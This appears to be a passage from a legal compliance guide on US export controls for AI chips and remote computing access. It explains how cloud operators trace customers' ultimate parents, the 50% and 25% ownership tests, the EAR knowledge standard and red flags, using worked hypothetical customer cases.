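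The operator starts by asking for the customer's certificate of incorporation, its registration number, the names of its directors and the address where its senior managers actually work. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's 2025 guidance on chip smuggling advises sellers to check when a customer was incorporated and whether its ownership structure shows a headquarters in a covered country. The date is useful because the first chip controls came in October 2022, and a company formed soon afterwards may exist to get around them, though most such companies are innocent. The identity documents prove that a company exists and who may sign for it, but they don't show who is in charge.

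Next, the operator gets a registry extract for the customer and for each company above it. The contents vary by country. Singapore's company registry sells a profile that names the shareholders, Hong Kong companies list theirs in annual returns, and China's public company database names the owners of most private firms. The Cayman Islands registry does not publish shareholders, and ownership chains often lead there. An extract names the legal owner, who may be holding the shares for someone else. Singapore and many other countries keep a second register of the people who actually control a company, but the public can't search Singapore's, so the operator has to ask the customer for the copy it keeps.

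From the extracts, the operator draws an ownership chart that shows each company's shares, votes and headquarters. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, the group is the parent, because it controls the holding company and the holding company controls the customer. A common mistake is to multiply the percentages, which gives 36% and makes the group look like a minority owner.

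Published accounts can confirm a customer's ultimate parent, because a parent normally combines its subsidiaries' results with its own. Many companies also have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code whose free public record names the ultimate parent that consolidates their accounts. Foreign companies listed in New York put the address of their principal executive offices on the front of their annual reports. These sources have large gaps, because companies may give a reason instead of naming a parent in the identifier record, many private groups publish no accounts, and investment funds often don't consolidate the companies they own.

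Control without a majority takes more judgment. The operator needs the customer's articles of association and any shareholders' agreement, and should look for:

- shares with extra votes
- a right to appoint most of the directors or the chief executive
- an agreement that makes one shareholder vote as another directs
- contracts that hand a company's profits and decisions to someone who owns none of it
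- loans that the lender can turn into a controlling stake

Ordinary investors hold vetoes over issuing new shares or selling the company to protect their money, and can't use them to run the business. A veto over the yearly budget or the choice of chief executive is closer to control. Public registers rarely hold the agreements that grant these vetoes, so the operator depends on the customer to produce them and would miss any rights granted in a secret side letter.

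A director of the customer then certifies the result in a signed statement that gives the company's headquarters, its ultimate parent, every known owner in a covered country and any arrangement for control. The director also promises to report changes, since the operator will have to repeat the check when ownership changes. Requiring a signature makes somebody at the customer read the question, and a false answer gives the operator grounds to end the contract. But a company set up to evade the rule will sign a false statement, so an operator that collected only signatures would struggle to call its diligence "robust".

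Somebody outside the sales team should check a customer's answers about its headquarters and ultimate parent against a source the customer did not supply. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) recommend screening every party to a transaction against the Entity List, the agency's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive specified items. BIS's *Address Screening* (2024) "strongly recommends" checking addresses as well as names, because the list includes some addresses at which any company needs a license. The reviewer should search for Chinese companies by their names in Chinese characters, because dozens of companies can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet. Job advertisements and executives' public profiles can show where a company's managers really work.

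These lists can't establish who the parent is, since most Chinese companies aren't on any of them. Commercial ownership databases can help, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS has pointed companies toward private screening services. But the databases draw on the same registries the operator has already searched, so two that agree may both rely on the same old filing.

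Finally, the operator classifies the customer as covered, not covered or unresolved. Someone with the authority to turn away the business should sign the finding and write down the reasons. It is prudent to count unresolved customers toward the 12 million threshold for the time being. The legal effect of a customer's refusal to answer a question depends on the EAR's standard of knowledge.

### The 50 percent test

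The 50% rule that a chip supplier or bank may mention when an operator asks how to trace ownership is a separate test from the one for headquarters and ultimate parent. It comes from a September 2025 BIS rule usually called the Affiliates Rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions on parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List to foreign companies in which those parties own 50% or more. The rule also covered companies owned by certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

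The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will return on that date, more than a month before existing services need licenses under § 744.24.

According to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, the rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, even if they are on different lists. If one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, the firm reaches 50% and becomes restricted. The calculation restarts at the next level down, so if that firm owns half of a fourth company, the fourth is restricted too, although the listed owners' combined economic share of it is only 25%. Restrictions pass down to subsidiaries but never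 up to a listed company's parent.

The test is based only on ownership, so a listed company with 49% of a customer's shares would not trigger it, even if it controlled every seat on the board. BIS still treats a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must work out the percentage or, if it can't, get a license before going ahead.

BIS borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury Department's sanctions office. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, argued that the test "does not translate cleanly" to export controls, because the Treasury has one consolidated list and ownership intelligence gathered by the government (USCBC, 2025). This objection is stronger for the ultimate-parent test. An operator checking for listed owners can start from a list of names, but BIS publishes no list of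 companies whose parents are in covered countries.

The 50% test doesn't decide whether a cloud operator's customer counts toward the threshold. A Chinese parent makes its subsidiary a covered customer even if the parent is on no list, while a listed parent in Dubai doesn't. The Affiliates Rule would matter more when the operator hands over hardware or controlled software, or when a listed company owns half of the operator itself. The operator can record listed owners' percentages with little extra work while drawing the chart, and will then have them if the suspension ends in January. Even during the suspension, supplying a company that acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one would probably still break the rules, according to BIS's view as quoted by Kharon.

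### The 25 percent test and the 2024 identification proposal

In January 2024 BIS proposed rules that would make American providers of infrastructure as a service identify their customers much as banks do. The main aim was to stop foreign hackers from attacking American targets with rented American servers. *Cloud Services Compliance*, by Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, describes duties for both providers and foreign resellers to verify, monitor and report on foreign users.

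Each provider would have had to keep a written customer identification program. It would have asked every new customer for enough information to tell whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. It would have collected a name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach the account from foreign customers. The provider would have verified each customer's identity, through documents or otherwise, and followed set procedures for refusing, restricting or closing an account when it could not. It would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certified its program to the Commerce Department every year.

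The proposal defines a "beneficial owner" as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. Because this definition covers only individuals, a provider that relies on it can easily miss the company that is the customer's ultimate parent. Suppose a Shenzhen group owns all of a Singapore customer, and 30 people each own a small part of the group. Nobody reaches 25%, so the provider would record whoever runs the business and might never record the Shenzhen group.

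The proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could have supplied a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own identification program, and would have had to give the department a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the provider had evidence that a reseller was not running its program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious hacking, it would have had to act against the reseller's account. If continuing the relationship raised the risk of malicious hacking, the provider would have had to end it within 30 days.

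Another part would have required a provider to report to the department within 15 days when a foreign customer's business with it could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have had the same time to report to its American supplier, which would then have passed the report on. The department could also have banned or restricted accounts from particular countries or persons, and exempted providers with strong programs against abuse.

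The comment period closed in April 2024. One response, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), describes the coalition's members as mostly small and medium-sized businesses. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule, and no operator has duties under it today. It rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, on identifying customers, in January 2021. President Biden signed the second, on AI, in 2023. The AI order called for the training reports and the duties on resellers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Commerce could still finish the customer-identification part under the 2021 order, but it would need a new legal basis for much of the rest.

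The example operator is a Malaysian company, not an American provider, so even a final version of the proposal would have required it to have a program only if it resold an American company's cloud services. The proposal is still a useful model for a form, as long as the operator adds questions about parent companies.

| | Ultimate parent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | October 2023 chip rule; November 2026 rule | September 2025 Affiliates Rule | January 2024 proposal |
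| Looks for | A parent company headquartered in a covered country | Owners on certain US restricted-party lists | Individuals behind a customer |
| Control without majority ownership | Probably counts | Doesn't count, but is a warning sign | Counts if "substantial" |
| Several owners | No published method for combining them | Adds up all listed owners | Judges each person separately |
| Consequence | Customer counts toward the cloud threshold; needs a license to receive chips | Owner's restrictions apply to the company | Provider must identify the person |
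| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | Proposed only |

### Four hard cases

Many large Chinese internet companies have a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Such a company may list its shares in New York and control a Beijing business through contracts, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in parts of the industry. The ownership chart then ends in the Cayman Islands, which is not a covered country, so an operator that checks only the chart could miss a covered customer. If the holding company's chief executive and finance chief run it from Beijing, its headquarters is in Beijing, and both it and its Singapore subsidiary are covered. If the executives worked in California and the company only had a factory in Suzhou, it would not be covered, because operating in a place does not make that place the company's headquarters.

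A joint venture may have no ultimate parent, or two. Suppose a Chinese battery maker and a Japanese carmaker each own half of a company with its own management in Singapore. Neither owner can outvote the other, and neither would normally consolidate the venture's accounts. Read literally, the test may not cover the venture. That changes if the Chinese side appoints a chair with a casting vote, or if the two sides have agreed that it will run the business. The operator should also ask who gets the results, because a venture that trains a model for its Chinese owner is using computing "for" a covered company, even if the venture itself is not covered. BIS may also treat a half-owner as a parent, since it set the threshold in the Affiliates Rule at "50 percent or more." A cautious operator would count the venture as covered until BIS has answered the question.

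In a typical venture fund, outside investors supply nearly all of the capital, but a general partner makes the decisions. A fund that holds 15% of a Singapore startup with ordinary investor rights is not a parent, even if the fund is Chinese. If it holds 60%, the ownership chart continues upward through the general partner, and the result depends on where that firm runs the fund. The startup would probably be a covered customer if the partners run the fund from Hong Kong, but not if they run it from San Francisco, even if Chinese investors had put in half the money, unless those investors could replace the general partner or direct its choices. The published accounts won't help much with this, because of the way funds report the companies they own.

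The last case is a company that started in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore. BIS's guidance sets no waiting period and doesn't make a company's origin permanent, so a real move should count, but the operator has to decide whether the move was real. If the founders, the finance chief and the people who approve spending now live and work in Singapore, and a new Singapore company owns the old Beijing one, the group is probably outside the test. If the Beijing company still owns the Singapore one, the group is inside the test regardless of the new office. Many companies will fall in between, for example with a chief executive who spends half the month in each city and most of the engineers still in Beijing. Having most of the engineers in Beijing is weak evidence that the headquarters is there, but it matters for another reason. If the Beijing subsidiary's staff use the chips,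 the operator faces the same problem as with the German carmaker, except that this subsidiary's managers ran the whole group a year ago.

### Customer A

Customer A's identity documents show that it incorporated in Singapore in February 2023, four months after the first chip controls. Its registered address belongs to a corporate service firm. A video call and a lease confirm that its chief executive and finance chief work in a Singapore office, so its own headquarters is in Singapore. Whether its remote access needs a license now depends on its parent.

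The Singapore registry shows that a Hong Kong company holds 55% of A and eight local managers share the rest. The Hong Kong company's annual return lists a single shareholder, a company in the Cayman Islands. The public record ends there, so the neocloud asks A for the Cayman company's register of shareholders. The register lists a Hangzhou software group with 48%, a private investor in Singapore with 32% and a Singapore fund with 20%.

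Multiplying the percentages gives the Hangzhou group 26.4% of A, but the group controls A through the companies in between. The neocloud finds this out by also asking for the shareholders' agreement, which obliges the private investor to vote as the Hangzhou group directs. That gives the group 80% of the votes in the Cayman company. The Cayman company controls the Hong Kong company, which has a majority in A.

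A's director signs a certificate that describes the Hangzhou group as a minority investor, but an independent check shows that the group's Chinese-language annual report lists A as a consolidated subsidiary. No company in the chain is on the Entity List. The group's largest shareholder is its founder, an individual, so the group has no parent company. The neocloud records the Hangzhou group as A's ultimate parent and A as a covered customer.

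The other two tests would have given different results. If the Hangzhou group were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, A would not be automatically restricted, because the group's 48% stake in the Cayman company is just short of 50%. Under the 2024 proposal, the private investor's indirect share of A is 17.6%, below the 25% line, so the form would list only whoever had substantial control.

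Customer A's 600 chips now count toward the threshold. The annual report also names the Hangzhou group's other subsidiaries, and the neocloud can ask customer C whether any of them are among its users.

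## The knowledge standard and red flags

Section 744.24 requires a license only when the party making the transfer has "knowledge" of the restricted use. If the neocloud had accepted customer A's signed certificate calling the Hangzhou group a minority investor, and then supplied covered customers above the threshold, whether it broke the rule would depend on what it knew, or on what BIS could show it had avoided finding out.

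### What counts as knowing

The EAR's definition of "knowledge", in § 772.1, covers two states of mind. The first is "positive knowledge" that something is true or is substantially certain to happen. A neocloud has this if its files contain an annual report that lists the customer as a Chinese group's subsidiary. The second is "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", so a strong suspicion can be enough. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), which proposed changing the definition, quotes this wording.

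BIS can rarely prove directly what a manager suspected, so the definition of knowledge lets it infer awareness from conduct. One basis is "conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when a reviewer reads that a customer's chief executive works in Shenzhen and files the page without comment. The other is "willful avoidance of facts", as when a manager tells the reviewer not to order a registry extract because of what it might show. The definition alone doesn't treat an operator's honest misreading of the extract as knowledge.

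The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. It held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator accused of avoiding the facts would probably cite the decision, although it doesn't interpret the EAR.

Under § 744.24, an operator has to know both that a customer is covered and that the computing exceeds 12 million TPP. The operator has its own figures for the computing, so most disputes will be about whether it knew the customer was covered.

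Morrison Foerster reports that the test is knowledge "at the time of the transaction". If the neocloud learns in March that a customer it accepted in January has a Chinese parent, it may have done nothing wrong in January. But it would have that knowledge when it supplied any more chips, and BIS could argue that leaving the existing access open also counts as supplying chips with knowledge. The safe course is to suspend the part of the service above the threshold until a lawyer has reviewed the case.

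### "Reason to know" and carelessness

Section 772.1 of the EAR lists "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of one term, so all three have the definition given above. This differs from ordinary legal usage, in which a person has "reason to know" a fact if a sensible person with the same information would have worked it out.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes knowledge in a 2024 chip rule as "including a reason to know", and Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* describes BIS's 2025 policy on AI training as covering a provider that "knows, or has reason to know". Both descriptions fit the EAR, but a reader who gives "reason to know" its ordinary meaning will think the present standard is stricter than it is.

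In 2004, BIS proposed a definition of knowledge close to the ordinary meaning. A company would have had knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". BIS doesn't appear to have adopted the change, and a sentence that the proposal would have deleted from BIS's guidance on red flags is still there.

An invented example shows how much the wording could matter. Suppose one in twenty of the neocloud's Singapore applicants has a Chinese parent, and each of several warning signs is three times as common among those applicants as among the rest. If the signs are independent, the chance that an applicant has a Chinese parent is 14% with one sign, 32% with two, 59% with three and 81% with four. (They often aren't independent, since a young company is also likely to use a service firm's address.) Under the 2004 wording, the neocloud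 would have knowledge at three signs, but under the present wording it could argue that 59% is not a high probability. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because BIS said in 2004 that it saw no change from existing practice. In its experience, companies already treated the two phrases as equivalent.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would also cover reckless and negligent access. An operator can be negligent without suspecting anything if it takes less care than a reasonable operator would. The table shows how each standard applies to a reviewer who honestly overlooks a Shenzhen parent company on page 90 of a file.

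| Standard | Test | Likely result for the careless reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the EAR | Actual knowledge, or awareness of a high probability | No knowledge, unless the conduct suggests disregard or avoidance | In force |
| 2004 proposal | What a reasonable person would think more likely than not | Knowledge | Apparently never adopted |
| "Reckless" in H.R. 2683 | Ignoring a risk the operator was aware of | Not reckless | Proposed |
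| "Negligent" in H.R. 2683 | Less care than a reasonable operator would take | Probably negligent | Proposed |

### When BIS tells the company

Several of the EAR's end-use rules also allow BIS to notify a company that it needs a license for a particular customer or type of transaction. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. BIS sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 about sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before publishing its first general controls on such chips. The letter itself creates the license requirement, so the requirement applies regardless of the recipient's own opinion of the customer.

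BIS also sends milder letters that name a party as a diversion risk. These impose no license requirement, but the recipient has a red flag to resolve before it goes ahead. An operator should make sure both kinds of letter reach its compliance staff quickly, since a letter left unread in a general mailbox may still count as notice.

Public guidance can also put a whole industry on notice. In May 2025, BIS warned that Chinese firms had probably broken US rules in designing or making certain advanced chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says this "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". A cloud operator that adds Ascend servers to its fleet would now struggle to claim that it didn't suspect a violation.

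### The duty to ask

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells companies how to act under the knowledge standard. A company should first look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden user, use or destination. If there are none, it can rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the company has to inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. It may proceed if the flag has a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. In an interim final rule on chip factories, BIS (2025) says that submitting the facts means requesting an advisory opinion or applying for a license.

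A company may not keep itself ignorant to avoid these duties. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of salespeople who tell buyers not to discuss what the product is for. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

The supplement lists 29 red flags, and BIS says the list is not complete. Most concern physical goods. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or a freight company is listed as the final destination. In number 28, BIS warned cloud providers about helping certain foreign customers train models whose weights fell under classification 4E091. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed that classification, so the flag no longer applies to anything. Number 29 covers customers with owners on certain restricted-party lists. It came with the Affiliates Rule, which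 BIS has suspended. The November 2026 rule also amends part 732, so operators should work from the current list rather than an old compliance manual.

### How far "robust due diligence" changes this

Companies have always been free to take a customer's word unless "an express requirement in the EAR" says otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's demand for "robust due diligence" may be such a requirement, but it appears in the summary of the November 2026 rule, which explains the regulation and isn't part of its binding text. An operator's lawyer should therefore look for a matching duty in § 744.24 itself.

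If operators had a duty to check their customers, one that checked nobody would be in violation even if all its customers were Japanese banks. Without that duty, an operator would violate § 744.24 only by knowingly supplying covered customers above the threshold. Skipping the checks would still be risky, because BIS has told every data center to look into ownership, and an operator that chose not to would give the agency good evidence of willful avoidance.

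The old principle therefore barely applies to headquarters and ownership, which the operator has to ask about even if nothing looks wrong. It probably still applies to most other facts. If customer A says that it is training a translation model, and nothing suggests otherwise, the neocloud can still believe it. But BIS refers to due diligence "including" ownership, so it could expect operators to check more than that.

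BIS does not say how much checking is "robust". In its 2004 proposal, it offered a sensible standard, "an inquiry that is reasonable for a party in your circumstances", and expected more from a manufacturer negotiating a special order than from a distributor of standard goods. By that standard, a neocloud that spends two months negotiating a 600-chip contract should learn far more about its customer than a large cloud company learns about someone who rents one server with a credit card. The large company still needs a way to notice when that customer's account grows.

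In a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China, BIS explicitly requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access. This condition applies to companies that receive chips under licenses issued under the rule, not to every cloud operator.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published the warning about Chinese chips on 13 May 2025 together with two documents that matter more to cloud operators. One was the policy statement, mentioned in the first section, on training AI models for covered customers when the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement also applies to Americans who work for foreign operators. According to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, it covers any "support", including a contract or a job, that a US person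 provides with knowledge that it may assist such training. An American engineer at the Malaysian neocloud could therefore personally need a license.

The statement also contains a threat that doesn't depend on knowledge. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reports that BIS may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they have broken no rule. A listing could cut a neocloud off from new American chips and from support for the ones it has, which might hurt it more than a fine. Operators therefore have a strong reason to resolve doubts that they could legally ignore.

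The other document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is about smuggling, in which a buyer names one destination for the chips but sends them to another. Its red flags include a missing installation address and a data center that can't confirm it has the necessary infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* also lists sudden jumps in orders and residential addresses.

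An operator will usually first encounter this guidance as a buyer, when its supplier asks the questions. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the example neocloud's 250 servers need roughly 2.5 megawatts before cooling. If its electricity contract were for only 300 kilowatts, the supplier would have good reason to wonder whether the servers were going somewhere else. The neocloud should have its power contract, cooling specifications and floor plans ready, and should expect the supplier to ask about its customers too.

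When the operator checks its own customers, the questions about power and space don't apply, because the operator provides both. The checks on addresses, order sizes, incorporation dates and ownership still apply.

### Red flags and what resolves them

The table gives the main red flags in the order a cloud operator is likely to meet them. Some come directly from BIS's lists, and others, such as the location of logins, adapt the same ideas to rented computing.

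| Stage | Red flag | What would resolve it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Customer won't say what the chips are for | A specific account of the work that an engineer finds plausible | The account and the engineer's signed comments |
| Sign-up | Order looks too big for the business | A project that needs that many chips, and the money to pay for it | Project plan, estimate of computing needed, proof of funding |
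| Sign-up | Company is new or has little history | Founders with a relevant past and owners the operator can identify | Ownership chart, references, notes of a call |
| Sign-up | Address is a home or a service firm | Proof of where the managers work | Lease, dated notes of a visit or video call |
| Sign-up | Senior staff come from a company on the Entity List | Different owners, different work and no continuing ties | Career histories, written comparison of the two businesses |
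| Payment | An unrelated company pays | A contract that explains the payment, and the payer's own ownership | Contract, payer's registry extract, bank record |
| Payment | Customer pays a long contract in advance when monthly payment is normal | A discount the operator offered, or a known source of funds | The offer, proof of where the money came from |
| Use | Demand suddenly jumps | A product launch or training run that the customer can document | Dated request, plan, approval of the new limit |
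| Use | Logins come mainly from a covered country | Staff who travel or work there for a customer based elsewhere | Staff list, contracts, revised finding on headquarters |
| Use | The work doesn't match the stated purpose | A credible change of plan, reviewed as if the customer were new | New description of use, reviewer's decision |

For most of these flags, as with ownership, the useful evidence comes from third parties. It is harder to persuade a bank, a registry or an established business partner to lie. Documents can still be forged, so the reviewer should contact the issuer using details that the customer didn't supply.

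The explanation also has to address the concern the flag raises. Proof of funding shows that a four-person company can pay for 500 chips, but not why it wants them. BIS's flag about buyers who don't understand the product helps here, because a real AI team can usually say how large its model is, how much data it will use and roughly how long training will take on a given number of chips, while someone renting for another company may know only the number of chips.

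Some red flags on BIS's list are weaker evidence against cloud customers. Declining installation or training is suspicious in a buyer of factory equipment, but experienced AI teams normally install their own software. Recent founding dates and service addresses are common among startups, so a reviewer who treats them as serious warning signs will spend most of their time on innocent companies.

The operator's own purchases can also raise a red flag. BIS warns about items whose license history is uncertain, and about requests to service or upgrade them. If a dealer offers the neocloud 200 used H200s with no record of how they reached Malaysia, the neocloud should get that record or buy elsewhere.

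### Three cases

For these cases, suppose that customer B's computing is exempt and all of customer C's users are outside the control, so only customer A's 600 chips count. The neocloud can then supply other covered customers with 157 chips before crossing the threshold on the combined reading.

Suppose a ten-month-old drug-discovery company in Penang rents 200 chips. Its founders own it, but a Hong Kong company that isn't named in the contract makes the first payment. The customer says that a Swiss drugmaker commissioned the research and pays its Asian contractors through an office in Hong Kong. The neocloud reads the research contract, which requires all results to be sent to Basel. It finds the Hong Kong company in the drugmaker's published list of subsidiaries, then writes to the drugmaker's finance department at an address from its website. The department confirms the payment. This resolves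 the red flag, because the evidence shows that both the customer and the company it works for are outside the covered countries. The reviewer files the contract, the email and a short note of the decision, and will reopen the question if the Hong Kong office starts to direct the research.

**An owner the customer won't name.** A Singapore software company also asks for 200 chips. Its technical chief used to run engineering at a company that is now on the Entity List, and its largest shareholder is a Cayman Islands company. The customer refuses to produce the Cayman company's register, citing investor privacy. The neocloud proposes that an outside law firm inspect the register and report only the ultimate parent's name and headquarters. The customer refuses this too and sends a director's certificate instead.

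The second refusal is more worrying than the first, because the proposal would have protected the investors' privacy. The refusal still doesn't prove that the parent is Chinese, and the neocloud might truthfully say it doesn't know. But BIS warns that a company that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". The neocloud should turn the customer down or submit the facts to BIS. Cutting the rental to 157 chips would keep it below the threshold in § 744.24 even if the customer turned out to be covered, but the technical chief's links to a listed company would still raise concerns under rules that have no minimum. The neocloud declines and records its reasons where staff will find them if the same people apply again under another name.

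A Kuala Lumpur logistics company rents 200 chips in January. Its papers name a Malaysian owner, and the compliance reviewer approves the account. During the negotiations, the customer's manager had written to a salesperson that "head office in Shenzhen" still needed to approve the budget. The salesperson didn't think this was important and told nobody. In May, an engineer finds the message.

BIS says that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. The neocloud may therefore have had knowledge in January, even though its reviewer acted in good faith on papers that showed no problems. The remark was at the very least a red flag that required an inquiry. A single remark arguably falls short of the high probability needed for knowledge, but a head office that approves the customer's budget is close to the definition of a parent. BIS also says that a company without procedures for getting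 such information to senior staff may be self-blinding. The neocloud's position would be much worse if a sales manager had told the team to keep remarks like this out of the customer file.

In May the neocloud should preserve the message, suspend access above the threshold and call its lawyer before it says much to the customer. It could have avoided the problem by requiring salespeople to state on the sales form whether anyone had mentioned an owner, office or user in a covered country. This works only if salespeople don't lose their commission for answering yes.

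### Is the standard too vague?

Operators can fairly complain that two careful reviewers could read the same file and disagree about whether a red flag is resolved, and that BIS might tell them who was right only in an enforcement case. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but a small neocloud may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a connection to China, including many companies that the rule doesn't cover.

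BIS has heard similar complaints from the chip industry. In its 2025 rule on chip factories, BIS said companies had commonly asked for more detailed guidance, and it responded with what it called "objective, bright-line rules".

The same rule contains the best evidence against relying on a fixed checklist. In one of its red flags, BIS told factories to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance level. A designer could order a chip just under that transistor count and have another company package it into a product above the limit. A list of documents for cloud customers would have the same weakness, because if a registry extract, a lease and a signed certificate were always enough, someone would soon sell all three together.

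BIS began to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled unless the factory could show otherwise through approved companies or facts it could verify. This worked against evasion because it shifted the burden of proof, so the factory no longer had to catch the customer in a lie. A similar rule for cloud operators could presume that a customer is covered until an independent source confirms its ultimate parent. That would be clearer than "robust due diligence", but it would be hard on honest startups with private investors.

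The abandoned 2004 proposal contained another option, a safe harbor. Before shipping, a company could have reported a red flag to BIS and explained why it considered the flag resolved. If BIS agreed, the company would have been protected from enforcement over that flag, as long as it had withheld nothing and had no other knowledge of a problem. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. This is better than a checklist because an official would consider each explanation, so a standard set of papers wouldn't guarantee approval.

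The difficulty is the number of reports the cloud industry could produce. It could far exceed 149, BIS's count of the organizations that applied in 2003 for licenses triggered by knowledge. Forty-five days is also a long wait for a customer that wants chips within a week. BIS could limit the safe harbor to large rentals, where the stakes are highest and negotiations already take weeks, and publish a short list of minimum checks for everyone else while keeping the general duty to inquire. Operators that want something like this can propose it in their comments on the November 2026 rule.

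## How the duties fall on resellers, neoclouds and chip sellers

The neocloud could trace customer A's owners because it contracts with A directly. It has no contract with customer C's users, and the chipmaker usually has no contract with any of the neocloud's customers. But § 744.24 applies to computing that a data center supplies "directly or indirectly" to covered customers, so a chip seller may have to ask about companies three or four contracts away.

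### One chip's path to its user

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a server builder in Taiwan. The builder puts it into an eight-chip server and sells the server to the Malaysian neocloud, which installs it in a rented hall. Customer C rents the server and lets a robotics company in Penang train on it.

Nvidia has to ask which data center will receive the finished server and whom that data center will serve. It needs a license if it ships the chip knowing that covered customers will get more than 12 million TPP from the site. Nvidia often can't easily know this, because server makers buy its chips and sell the servers to data centers "either directly or through intermediaries" (Fortune, 2025). By March 2025, Nvidia had reportedly asked two server makers, Dell and Super Micro, to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Such an audit can reveal that a server is missing,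 but not whether someone in Beijing is using it remotely.

The builder usually makes the shipment into Malaysia, so it will often be the company that applies for a license. It knows the delivery address and the number of chips, and it can record which chip went into which server. This record is useful because individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The builder sees little of what happens to the servers after delivery. Fortune (2025) reported in July that NationGate, a Malaysian company, is the only builder in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's chips into AI servers. When NationGate sells a server to a Malaysian neocloud, the server doesn't cross a border, but the sale is an in-country transfer because it gives the server a new user within Malaysia.

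The neocloud has to check where its customers are headquartered and who owns them. It can see their contracts and payments, and how many chips each can start. It needs a license when a new customer or a bigger rental would take covered customers over the threshold. If the neocloud had a Chinese parent, its suppliers would have needed a license for the first chip. Hogan Lovells illustrates the November 2023 rule with a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located in another country. Crowell & Moring (2026) adds that BIS's May 2026 guidance does not require bona fide operators to stop using or servicing the chips they have. That concession concerns the older rule on hardware, so an operator shouldn't treat it as relief from the 90-day deadline in § 744.24.

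Some chip owners hire another company to run their machines. The operator creates the accounts and allocates the chips, so it sees more than the owner does. The two should agree in writing which one checks customers and applies for licenses.

Customer C is the only company in the chain that deals with the robotics company, so only C can easily ask for its ownership documents. The neocloud sees C's account and how heavily the machines are used. It may not see where the user is, because if C's users connect through C's website, every login can appear to come from C's servers in Singapore.

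The robotics company moves no chips and would not normally apply for a license, but it has to give C accurate answers about its owners and its work. If it lets a Shenzhen company run jobs through its account, it becomes a reseller, even if its contract uses a different term.

Two law firms differ on whose knowledge triggers the license requirement. Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must have the knowledge, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers only to "a party". Read literally, Wiley's wording means Nvidia could need a license because of something only C knew. Morrison Foerster's description is more plausible, because BIS would have trouble enforcing the requirement against a seller that had no way of finding out.

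### Who makes the transfer

When a data center crosses the threshold after its chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The phrase doesn't make clear whether "owner" means the owner of the data center, which could include a landlord, or the owner of the chips, which could include a leasing company. Under either reading, "other party making the transfer" implies that the owner and the operator need a license only when they make the transfer themselves by changing how the chips are used.

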